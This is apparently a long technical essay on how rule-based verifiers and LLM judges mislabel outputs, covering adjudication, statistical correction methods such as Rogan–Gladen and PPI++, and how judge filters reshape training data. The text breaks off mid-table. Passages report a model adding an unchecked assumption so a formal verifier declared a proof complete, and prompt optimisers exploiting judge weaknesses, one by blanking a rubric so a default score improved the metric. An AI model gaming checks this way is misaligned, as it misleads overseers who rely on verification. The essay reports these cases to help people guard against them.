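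Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a rule or a model. Evidence on test suites supports this conclusion, since three human-written tests accept wrong programs, while model-written checkers reject correct solutions.

### A repeatable label can be wrong every time

Deterministic labels are repeatable by definition, but a label is valid only if it records the property that people care about.

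Before testing any models, Yin and colleagues checked the rules that came with their 267 candidate tasks and threw out 45 because the rules or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of these, the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Only one of the 45 was removed because its verdict changed from run to run, so repeating runs would have missed nearly all the faults.

*Where the Verifier Fails* describes a rule that compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000. The rule rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more. That tolerance makes sense for a measured length but not for a count. Repeatability can make an error worse in training. Zhang points out that a weak test suite rewards the same wrong program every time the model writes it, so the error never averages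 out.

Disputes are harder to settle when a rule works as intended but checks the wrong property. An answer key, for example, checks only the final answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collects examples of correct answers with invalid reasoning. In one, the required answer is m + n, and a solution that finds 7 and 22 instead of 9 and 20 still gets the correct sum, 29. In another, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and then writes x = 73, the correct answer, in the next step.

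A judge that rejects a solution with a correct answer but flawed reasoning has made a false reject if the label is supposed to certify only the answer. If the label is supposed to certify the whole solution, the rule that accepted it has made a false accept. Neither reading is wrong in itself, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on every word of the solution, so a team that wants to teach sound reasoning should have the label certify the whole solution.

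*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions by three leading models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained at least one false step. This counts any false claim, including slips that don't affect the result, so the share with seriously flawed reasoning must be lower. In *GRACE* (2026), where models had to reason from a given text, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step that the text didn't support still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model had relied on facts it already knew, and sometimes it had corrected itself later.

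A judge's objection to the reasoning doesn't settle which is wrong either. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions. The models' average balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.64 without the reference answer to 0.80 with it. But nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, and there was no sign that the models got better at finding errors behind correct answers. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, two automated checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. Judges can therefore miss much of the bad reasoning in solutions that match the answer key.

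Proof checkers are more rigorous but have the same weakness. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, has a small core program called the kernel that verifies each step. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but does not check whether that statement correctly translates the original problem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and the meaning of a formula that uses it can change unnoticed.

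*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 findings from automated checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. This isn't a count of broken problems, because many findings are only warnings and the same fault can appear in several versions of a benchmark. The strongest evidence is the 398 findings that come with a mechanical certificate, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other.

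Contradictory assumptions are especially dangerous because they can be used to prove anything, including the theorem. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Its translation back into ordinary language passed as faithful to the original, but two of its assumptions could not both be true. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are most likely contradictory.

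A formal proof can also be empty because of something the model adds. In one case from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model was working on a program whose specification nothing could satisfy. It detected this and added an unchecked assumption to complete the proof, and the verifier then reported that everything was proved. A separate script now checks the model's code for such assumptions and overrides the verifier's result when it finds one. Here, as with the Fresnel zeros, a second deterministic rule can correct the first.

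Other questions about validity need a person, because running the checker again wouldn't answer them. The reviewers of *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, ask whether each checker tests all the essential conditions of the problem, and whether it accepts any valid construction or only the stored one.

### Who should have the last word?

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) argues that rules should have final authority and LLM judges should only advise. The argument draws on several months of running systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's prompts and an evaluation decided which versions to keep. Wahi saw optimisers exploit the judges' weaknesses. Under the proposal, a judge cannot overrule a mechanical check that rejects a change. It can still reject a change that passes the checks, because rules cannot detect some faults, such as a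 prompt that memorises its examples.

The case for this arrangement is strong where the rules are narrow and easy to verify. Confident writing doesn't change the result of a rule, and anyone who finds a bug in the rule can fix it permanently. But several of Wahi's own examples are failures of deterministic code or of labels. In one, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings, and the evaluation code filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 happened to be closer to the average reference rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the broken prompt. In another, a corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. In a third, a check rejected correct contract excerpts because they shared too few words with the passage a human reviewer had marked.

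Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose adding a learned model's scores to a strict checker's verdicts, because the checker alone gives no credit for partly correct answers and too little for alternative ones. Huang and colleagues use a simpler method, in which a judge reviews only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. On their fixed test data, this raised the share of correct answers that were accepted by about 3 percentage points, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

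The two positions correspond to two ways of combining verdicts. Wahi's accepts an output only if both the rule and the judge accept it, while the design by Huang and colleagues accepts it if either does. The table applies both methods to the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, assuming that the two verifiers' mistakes are independent, and gives the precision at a base rate of 30%.

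| Accept the answer if | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule accepts | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
| The judge accepts | 33.6% | 16.2% | 52% |
| Both accept | 0% | 24.9% | 100% |
| Either accepts | 33.6% | 1.7% | 56% |

Adding this judge to this rule does not improve the filter. Requiring both to accept an answer discards more correct answers without removing any wrong ones, and requiring only one to accept lets many wrong answers into the data. If the judge accepted only 3% of wrong answers, the last row's precision would be about 93%, and accepting some wrong answers to gain more correct ones might be worthwhile on tasks where correct answers are scarce.

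The better arrangement therefore depends on which of the rule's verdicts we can trust. An answer-matching rule is nearly always right when it accepts, so a careful judge should check its rejections. A test suite that covers few cases is less reliable when it accepts, so a judge or further tests should check the programs that pass. When the team can easily generate more outputs, it can often leave the rule's false rejections uncorrected, provided that the rule doesn't systematically exclude one kind of correct answer.

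### How to adjudicate a sample

The coding team has to examine some of the disputed programs to find out whether its own judge or its own tests are wrong, because no general rate can settle that. In this process, called adjudication, the team draws a random sample from each of the two kinds of dispute, and someone competent decides whether each output is correct. The team then counts each error against the verifier that made it.

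The adjudicator should see neither the judge's verdict nor the rule's label. Yeadon and colleagues showed why with seven of their models. When they told the models that wrong answers in physics solutions were known to be correct, the share of solutions in which the models reported an error fell by 66 percentage points. When they supplied a false "correct" answer that contradicted a faultless solution, the share rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a correct step in the middle of the reasoning. Humans may be less suggestible, but an adjudicator who knows the label could easily make the same mistake. Mixing in some undisputed outputs also helps, since otherwise the adjudicator knows that every case is disputed.

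A written criterion matters as much as blinding. In *Fyan* (2026), experts and an LLM judge accepted one formal statement because they assumed that a space had finite dimension, as the source textbook does throughout. An audit rejected the statement because the assumption was missing. The audit was right by *Fyan*'s criterion, which doesn't allow readers to fill in missing conditions, but the experts would have been right under a more lenient one.

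Some questions have no single right answer. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 questions during labelling because they were ill-posed or allowed more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard. Adjudicators need a way to set such questions aside, because counting them against either verifier would be arbitrary. Yeadon and colleagues also found that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

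Adjudicators also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear-algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the assumption of finite dimension, which they call essential. But the theorem is true without it, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement (given the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard library uses). The Lean version is just more general than the exercise.

One pass is therefore rarely enough. When Zhang first had a person check 24 of the disputed programs blind, eight of the verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. Zhang then wrote explicit rules for excusing a program and applied them to all 2,821. As the rules improved, the share of programs counted as truly wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Each new rule could only lower the share by excusing more programs, so 47.6% is a cautious figure, though some of the excuses may have been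 too generous.

Language models can do part of the checking. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) had two models independently grade the reasoning behind 239 correct answers. The grades matched on 228, and the paper used one of the models together with a manual review to settle the other 11. This takes little human effort, but two models, or a larger panel, can make the same mistake.

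People can check every answer in a small sample. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 answers at random from LoCoMo, a benchmark that tests memory of long conversations, and compared an LLM judge's verdicts with human ones. They matched on 93. The judge accepted five wrong answers, which had incomplete lists or mistakes about time, and rejected two correct ones because it didn't recognise a valid paraphrase. The humans marked 71 answers correct and 29 wrong, so the judge's precision was 93% (69 of 74), but it accepted 17% of the wrong answers (5 of 29). Its verdicts also correlated more strongly with the human ones than a word-overlap score did (0.83 against 0.55), which supports using judges for free-form answers.

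Suppose the imaginary judge's results on the coding team's 1,000 programs include 210 apparent false accepts and 30 apparent false rejects. The team adjudicates 70 of the 210 and finds that 20 are correct programs that a faulty test rejected, which suggests that about 60 of the 210 are correct. It also adjudicates all 30 apparent false rejects and finds that 10 are programs with bugs that the tests missed. After these corrections, the judge looks considerably better, as the third column of the table shows.

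| | Every label taken as true | Disputes adjudicated | Joint accepts also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 35% | 32% |
| Precision | 56% | 69% | 63% |
| False-accept rate | 30% | 23% | 26% |
| False-reject rate | 10% | 6% | 6% |

But this correction is biased in the judge's favour. Every dispute is first counted as an error by the judge, so adjudicating disputes can remove errors from the judge's count but never add any. The missing errors are among the outputs on which the judge and the rule agree, such as the program that starts its maximum at 0, which may pass the tests and which the judge may also accept because its code is tidy. Suppose the team also checks 50 of the 270 programs that both accepted and finds five wrong. At that rate, about 27 of the 270 are wrong, which would lower the judge's precision from 69% to 63%. The 490 programs that both rejected need a similar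 check, since any correct ones are false rejects that neither verifier would reveal.

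## How is the gap estimated from a few checked labels?

Trusted labels are expensive when someone has to adjudicate them, while a judge can grade any number of outputs cheaply. A team therefore often has a calibration set of a few hundred outputs with both a judge verdict and a trusted label, and a much larger set with only verdicts. Two families of methods combine these sets to estimate the base rate. Both treat the calibration labels as true, so labelling mistakes that adjudication misses carry over into the estimate.

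### Inverting the pass rate

The formula for the judge's pass rate, a = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR, can be rearranged as a = FPR + θ·J. If every output were wrong, the judge would pass a share FPR of them, and each extra point of base rate adds J points to the pass rate. Solving for the base rate gives

θ = (a − FPR) / J

Lee and colleagues write the same formula using the judge's specificity (1 − FPR), the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The imaginary judge has a specificity of 0.7, so a pass rate of 48% corrects to (0.48 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.30, the true base rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

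Nobody knows the error rates exactly, so the team estimates them from the calibration set and puts the estimates into the formula. The result can be impossible. If the judge passed only 28% of a batch, the formula would give (0.28 − 0.3)/0.6, or about −3%. Lee and colleagues cut the interval off at 0 and 1. If J is zero, the formula fails because the judge's pass rate is the same at every base rate.

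### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The corrected estimate has three sources of error: the pass rate, the false-accept rate and the TPR all come from finite samples. With n judged outputs and a calibration set of m₀ wrong and m₁ correct outputs, its variance is approximately

[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J²

Suppose the team has 100 correct and 100 wrong calibration outputs, and the imaginary judge has graded so many other outputs that the first term is negligible. The other two terms, 0.49 × 0.21/100 and 0.09 × 0.09/100, add up to 0.00111. Dividing by J², or 0.36, gives a variance of about 0.0031 and a standard error of 5.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, either way, so it runs from 19% to 41%.

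Collecting more verdicts would hardly narrow the interval, which is plus or minus 12 points with only 1,000 judged outputs. With unlimited verdicts, about 93% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-accept rate, because most of the outputs are wrong and a small error in that rate applies to every wrong output.

A weak judge requires more calibration labels because the variance formula divides by J². A judge that accepts 75% of correct outputs and 45% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, compared with 0.6 for the imaginary judge. With the same 200 calibration outputs, the weaker judge's interval is 24 points either way, and the team would need about five times as many labels to match the imaginary judge's interval. Halving J quadruples the variance, and the rest of the increase comes from the weaker judge's error rates being closer to 50%, which makes them harder to estimate.

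The interval is trustworthy if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the imaginary judge's error rates, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration outputs, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. Their intervals contained the true accuracy in close to 95% of runs at every accuracy they tried, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel. For small samples, they add one success and one failure to the count behind each error rate to keep the estimate away from 0 and 1. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they extended 9 to 13 points either way, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

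A team using a judge as a filter needs to know the judge's precision more than the base rate, and the correction estimates precision even less exactly. The same 200 calibration outputs give an estimate of 56% for the imaginary judge's precision, give or take 20 points. Labelling 200 randomly chosen accepted outputs would measure it to within 7 points.

### Dividing the calibration budget

Since the two error rates contribute unequally to the variance, Lee and colleagues propose labelling unequal numbers of correct and wrong outputs. Their procedure starts with a pilot of, for example, ten outputs of each kind, which gives rough error rates. It then sets

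m₀/m₁ = (1/a − 1) · √(FPR/FNR)

where FNR is the false-reject rate. The ratio favours wrong outputs when the judge passes few outputs or when false accepts are its more common error. For the imaginary judge it is (1/0.48 − 1) × √3, or about 1.9, so a budget of 200 becomes 130 wrong outputs and 70 correct ones. This narrows the interval from 10.9 points either way to 9.8.

The rule is an approximation for judges with small error rates. Minimising the variance formula directly would give a sample of about 156 wrong and 44 correct outputs, with an interval of 9.5 points. A random sample of 200 would contain about 140 wrong and 60 correct outputs and give an interval of 9.6 points, so at this base rate the rule does slightly worse than random sampling.

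A team can't know whether an output is correct before labelling it, so to find 100 correct outputs at a base rate of 30%, it would have to label about 333. The procedure makes more sense for a team that already has labelled outputs, or that can make wrong outputs by planting faults in correct ones, though a judge may catch planted faults at a different rate than natural ones.

### Starting from the labels instead

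If the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs, the share that is correct is already an estimate of the base rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator ignores it and uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the labelled share and uses the judge's verdicts to adjust it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the improved version, which for a base rate is

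estimate = share correct among labelled outputs + λ · (judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose 33% of 200 labelled outputs are correct, and the judge passes 50% of those 200 but 48% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample is probably a little better than average, so the 33% estimate should come down. With λ = 0.5, it becomes 0.33 + 0.5 × (0.48 − 0.50) = 0.32, or 32%.

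The weight λ determines how much the verdicts affect the estimate. At λ = 0 only the labels count, and λ = 1 gives the original PPI. With m labelled and N unlabelled outputs, the best value is the covariance of verdict and label divided by the variance of the verdicts, then divided by 1 + m/N. For the imaginary judge at a base rate of 30% and with unlimited unlabelled outputs, this is 0.126/0.2496, or about 0.5. A judge whose verdicts carry no information gets a weight of zero, so with enough labels PPI++ is never less precise than labels alone, whereas a bad judge can make the original PPI estimate worse.

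The table compares the methods for the imaginary judge, with 200 randomly chosen labelled outputs, a base rate of 30% and unlimited verdicts.

| Method | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.6 |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 6.3 |
| PPI++ (best λ) | 5.3 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse than not using the judge at all. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even original PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen if the calibration set is a random subset of the outputs. It also shows that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest possible variance in this setting.

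PPI can correct for a biased judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student tests a plain-writing mode that makes a model's text shorter. The judge tends to give longer answers higher scores (the correlation is 0.43), so it scores the new mode too low. The student labels 15 random items from each condition without knowing which condition they came from, and PPI uses these labels to measure the judge's bias and correct for it. This works only if the labelled items are a random sample and the labels are good.

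The coding team meets the first requirement, because it picked its 200 tasks with tests at random from the 2,000. But it has five programs per task, and programs for the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The 1,000 labels so carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, and an interval that ignores this would be too narrow. The team can account for this with a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks, rather than single programs, with replacement many times and measures how much the estimate varies.

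### When the calibration outputs differ from the new ones

With Rogan–Gladen, labels from one batch can be reused on the next if the judge's two error rates stay the same, even if the base rate changes. PPI and PPI++ require the labelled and unlabelled outputs to come from the same distribution, so a change in the base rate alone is enough to bias them.

The table shows what happens if the team calibrates the imaginary judge at a base rate of 30% and then applies the correction to a new batch without labelling any of it.

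| New batch | Judge's pass rate | True base rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 48% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Base rate falls to 10% | 36% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| False-accept rate rises to 50% | 62% | 30% | 53% | 37% |

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because of cases like the one in the second row. Teams often build calibration sets in advance to study a judge's mistakes, so the sets contain a different mix of right and wrong answers from the outputs that arrive later. In a simulation, they kept the true accuracy of the new outputs at 50% and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, while Rogan–Gladen was not.

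The simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, an assumption that may not hold in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's false-accept rate can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answer length, style or the type of prompt might change the error rates between datasets. They suggest estimating error rates and correcting for them separately in each group, such as short and long answers. That would help with features the team thinks to measure, but it splits an already small calibration set into smaller parts.

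### One calibration set for two models

Fiedler tested sharing calibration data between models, in simulations and on real answers, and found that it can reverse the result of a comparison. Sharing is most attractive when a team compares models, because the team can label one model's answers and use the correction for every later model. This works if the judge's error rates don't depend on which model wrote the answers.

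A judge with the same error rates on both models multiplies their true difference by J, so the correction simply divides the difference in pass rates by J. But the division also magnifies any difference that arises because the judge treats the two models differently. If the judge was calibrated on one model, its error in the other model's estimated accuracy is

(θ·ΔTPR + (1 − θ)·ΔFPR) / J

where θ is the other model's accuracy, ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the amounts by which the judge's rates on that model differ from the calibrated ones, and J is the calibrated value. If the imaginary judge accepted 80% of a new model's correct answers instead of 90%, and that model was right 75% of the time, the estimate would be 12.5 points too low.

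PPI++ has the same problem if it also shares labels across models. Fiedler shows that PPI++ is unbiased for a model without its own labels only when λ is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, scored by a judge whose two error rates were equal. In one set of simulations, J differed by 0.05 between the models while its overall level varied. Intervals from a shared Rogan–Gladen correction contained the true value too rarely even at moderate J, and the bias grew as J fell. In the other set, J was 0.3 on the first model and the same or higher on the second. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw pass rates. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model removed much of this bias but were very noisy. PPI++ with labels for each model kept coverage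 close to 95% as J fell, and was comparatively stable as the difference in J grew.

For the real test, Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning. The judge saw this reasoning without the final answer letter and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, treating Gemma as a new model with no labels of its own.

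On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Labels used | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | Both models, twice as many | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
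| PPI++ | Both models, same total as shared | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++ | Both models, twice as many | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The judge's J was much lower on Gemma's answers (0.09) than on Qwen's (0.38), mostly because it accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. As a result, it passed 70% of Gemma's answers and 83% of Qwen's. The shared correction subtracted Qwen's false-accept rate of about 60% from Gemma's pass rate, then divided the result by Qwen's J of 0.38. This gave Gemma an estimated accuracy of about 24%, less than a third of the true figure. The correction failed in the same way with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, giving a shared estimate of −21.8 points and an interval entirely below zero.

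PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and with Mistral Large both of its intervals miss the true value. On Gemma's side, J is 0.09, which makes λ less than 0.1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled questions and a bad judge can't be the main reason for the error. The random third probably contained questions that suited Gemma better than the rest did. All the PPI++ estimates used the same split, so their errors aren't independent.

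Fiedler proposes checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a correction. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning, because the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13. It would not have done so in mathematics, where J was 0.40 on Gemma's answers and 0.52 on Qwen's, and the interval for the difference included zero. The true difference between the models there was 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference.

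In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The raw difference was almost exactly right by accident, because the judge overestimated both accuracies by about 39 points. In engineering, where Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, the shared correction gave 20.8 and PPI++ gave 4.4, again with an interval that included the true value.

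The check on J also requires labels for every model, which removes much of the promised saving. A team that has those labels might as well use them in PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the team can't get fresh labels and has good evidence, from several earlier models, that the judge's error rates don't change. Four subjects and two small models are too few to show how often sharing fails, but the mathematics example shows that a reassuring check on J doesn't make sharing safe.

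### How many labels a judge can save

How much a judge improves a PPI++ estimate depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the labels. With unlimited verdicts, n labels give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without a judge. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ)/[a(1 − a)], which is 0.30 for the imaginary judge at a base rate of 30%. With this judge, 200 labels therefore give as precise an estimate as about 287 labels would without one.

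*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can do better than this when the labels and verdicts are binary, the labelled outputs are a uniform random sample, and the method uses only the labels and verdicts, without modelling the questions. It also proves that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the label at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

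A judge that accepts everything carries no information, yet if a model is right 90% of the time, that judge agrees with the label 90% of the time. A judge that agrees less often may still carry some information. On such a model, for example, the imaginary judge would agree with the label 88% of the time and still make each label worth 1.3 labels.

Calling such a judge "no better than the model it grades" makes sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. In the main experiment, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the judge answered each question itself, and its answers replaced the answer key. The best possible factor stayed below two for every pair of models except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of expert labels for some models but did not fully double it for any. In earlier studies that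 Dorner and colleagues review, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. Dorner and colleagues show that at any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%, a judge can have an unbiased pass rate and still provide no reduction. J is more informative because ρ² can't exceed it. A judge with a J of 0.5 or less therefore can't more than double the effective number of labels on any model. Mistral Large, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers, could have added at most about 10%.

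The limit has exceptions. If a judge makes a fraction ε of the mistakes the model makes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could in principle make each label worth four. This could happen when checking is much easier than solving, or when a team trains a specialised judge. The factor can also exceed two when the judge gives probabilities, which carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, the factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

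Sampling separately within subjects can also avoid the limit, since a judge that is weaker overall than the model it evaluates may be stronger in some subjects. This made little difference on MMLU's 57 subjects. The factor stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, and exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

The variance formulas imply that, with a random calibration set and unlimited judge verdicts, Rogan–Gladen beats labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. Above the same threshold, PPI++ more than doubles the value of a label. A judge with equal error rates needs a J above 0.71 to pass this threshold. In 2026, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for their correction to beat labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The labels there are users' votes, which are partly a matter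 of taste, so even an excellent judge would disagree with many of them. On AlpacaEval, which Lee and colleagues consider easier to judge, GPT-4.1-mini passed the threshold. A good enough judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, but a team has to measure ρ on its own outputs before counting on this.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that two versions of the same agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, which leaves a judge little difference to detect. A judge therefore saves many labels in comparing them only if it also tends to make the same mistakes on both, though combining several judges or using their probabilities can help.

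## How does a judge's filter change the data?

A calibration set can show that 56% of what the imaginary judge accepts is correct. It doesn't show how the accepted outputs differ from everything the model wrote, for example in their questions, methods or style. All of these changes follow from one identity. If an output makes up a share p of what the model writes, and the judge accepts it with probability A, then

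share after filtering = p · A / a

where a is the judge's overall acceptance rate. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use the same rule to define rejection sampling for a single question. Outputs that the judge accepts more often than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. A filter can't add anything that the model never writes.

The identity also holds for groups of outputs, with A as the group's average acceptance probability. For example, if 30% of outputs are correct, the imaginary judge multiplies that share by 0.9/0.48, raising it to 56%.

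Someone who inspects only the accepted set can find the judge's false accepts but not its false rejects, which here are 3% of all outputs. Losing those outputs matters little unless they differ from the ones that stay, which they may. Suppose a fifth of the correct solutions use an unusual method, and the judge accepts 60% of those and 97.5% of the others. It accepts 90% of correct solutions overall, but the unusual method's share falls from 20% of all correct solutions to 13% of the accepted ones.

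False accepts can also change the style of the data. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines programs that passed the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Some of these programs failed a longer test suite. For every model, these false accepts followed naming conventions, commenting habits and length limits less well than the correct programs did.

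Filtering on even a perfect correctness label changes the style of the data, because correctness is related to other features. In every set of tasks in *Give Up to Get More* (2026), correct outputs were shorter than wrong ones, and questions with lower pass rates had longer outputs. Filtering on correctness alone would therefore make the average output shorter, so a drop in length isn't evidence of a biased judge.

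### A filter checked by people

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, used a judge to filter question–answer pairs about two IBM technical manuals. The pairs were for testing rather than training, but the filter works in the same way. Llama 3.1 70B rated each pair from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers kept only those rated 10. This cut one set from 2,269 pairs to 1,554 and the other from 425 to 313.

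Three experts examined 50 pairs from each set. They marked 15 from the larger set and 9 from the smaller one as ill-formed, meaning the question or answer was vague, incomplete or unclear without its context. The filter removed 17 of these 24 pairs (about 71%).

Bhushan and colleagues don't report how many well-formed pairs the filter removed, but we can estimate it roughly from their figures. If 30% of the 2,269 pairs were ill-formed, there were about 680 of them. The filter removed 71% of these, or about 480 of the 715 pairs it dropped. The other 230 or so were well-formed, which gives a false-reject rate of about 15%. About 200 ill-formed pairs stayed in, so their share fell from 30% to 13%. The sample had only 24 ill-formed pairs, so the true removal rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, and the other estimates would change with it.

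### Easy and hard questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions, 80% of them correctly, and 1,000 hard questions, 10% of them correctly. The table compares filtering these answers with the imaginary judge and filtering them with a perfect label.

| | Before filtering | Judge's filter | Perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to easy questions | 1,000 | 780 | 800 |
| Answers to hard questions | 1,000 | 360 | 100 |
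| Hard questions' share of the data | 50% | 32% | 11% |
| Wrong answers, easy questions | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong answers, hard questions | 90% | 75% | 0% |
| Wrong answers, overall | 55% | 29% | 0% |

Both filters tilt the data towards easy questions. Hard questions make up 32% of the data under the judge and 11% under the perfect label, and the difference is due entirely to wrong answers that the judge accepts. Only 90 of the 360 hard answers it accepts are correct. Those 90 are 11% of all the correct answers it accepts, the same share as under the perfect label.

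The overall error rate of 29% is a poor guide to the error rate in either group. A team that checked a random sample of the accepted data would find about 71% of it correct and might not notice that three quarters of the hard answers were wrong.

When the filter changes the mix of difficulty, it also changes the mix of topics, even if the judge treats every topic alike. If most of the hard questions are about geometry, the filtered set will contain less geometry, and a larger share of the geometry that remains will be wrong.

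Real judges have different error rates on easy and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues found that judges reject correct solutions more often when the problem is hard. If the imaginary judge accepted only 70% of the correct hard answers, it would pass 70 correct answers and 270 wrong ones, so 79% of the hard answers it accepted would be wrong.

Judges that give scores can also favour easy tasks directly. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.59 between a task's average verifier score and how often the task was solved. A single threshold for all tasks would let through more solutions to easy tasks, including wrong ones. The correlation also makes the verifier look better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than it is. It scored the correct solution higher in 79% of pairs drawn from the whole benchmark, but in only 75% of pairs where both solutions were for the same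 task.

### Why later attempts bring in more wrong answers

When the judge rejects every answer to a question, a pipeline can sample again. For any one question, if the attempts are independent, an answer that the judge accepts on the eighth attempt is as likely to be correct as one it accepts on the first. But the questions that still need an eighth attempt are mostly hard, and most accepted answers to hard questions are wrong.

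The next table uses the same judge and equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The pipeline stops working on a question as soon as the judge accepts an answer.

| Attempts allowed | Hard questions' share | Wrong answers, whole set | Wrong answers among those just added |
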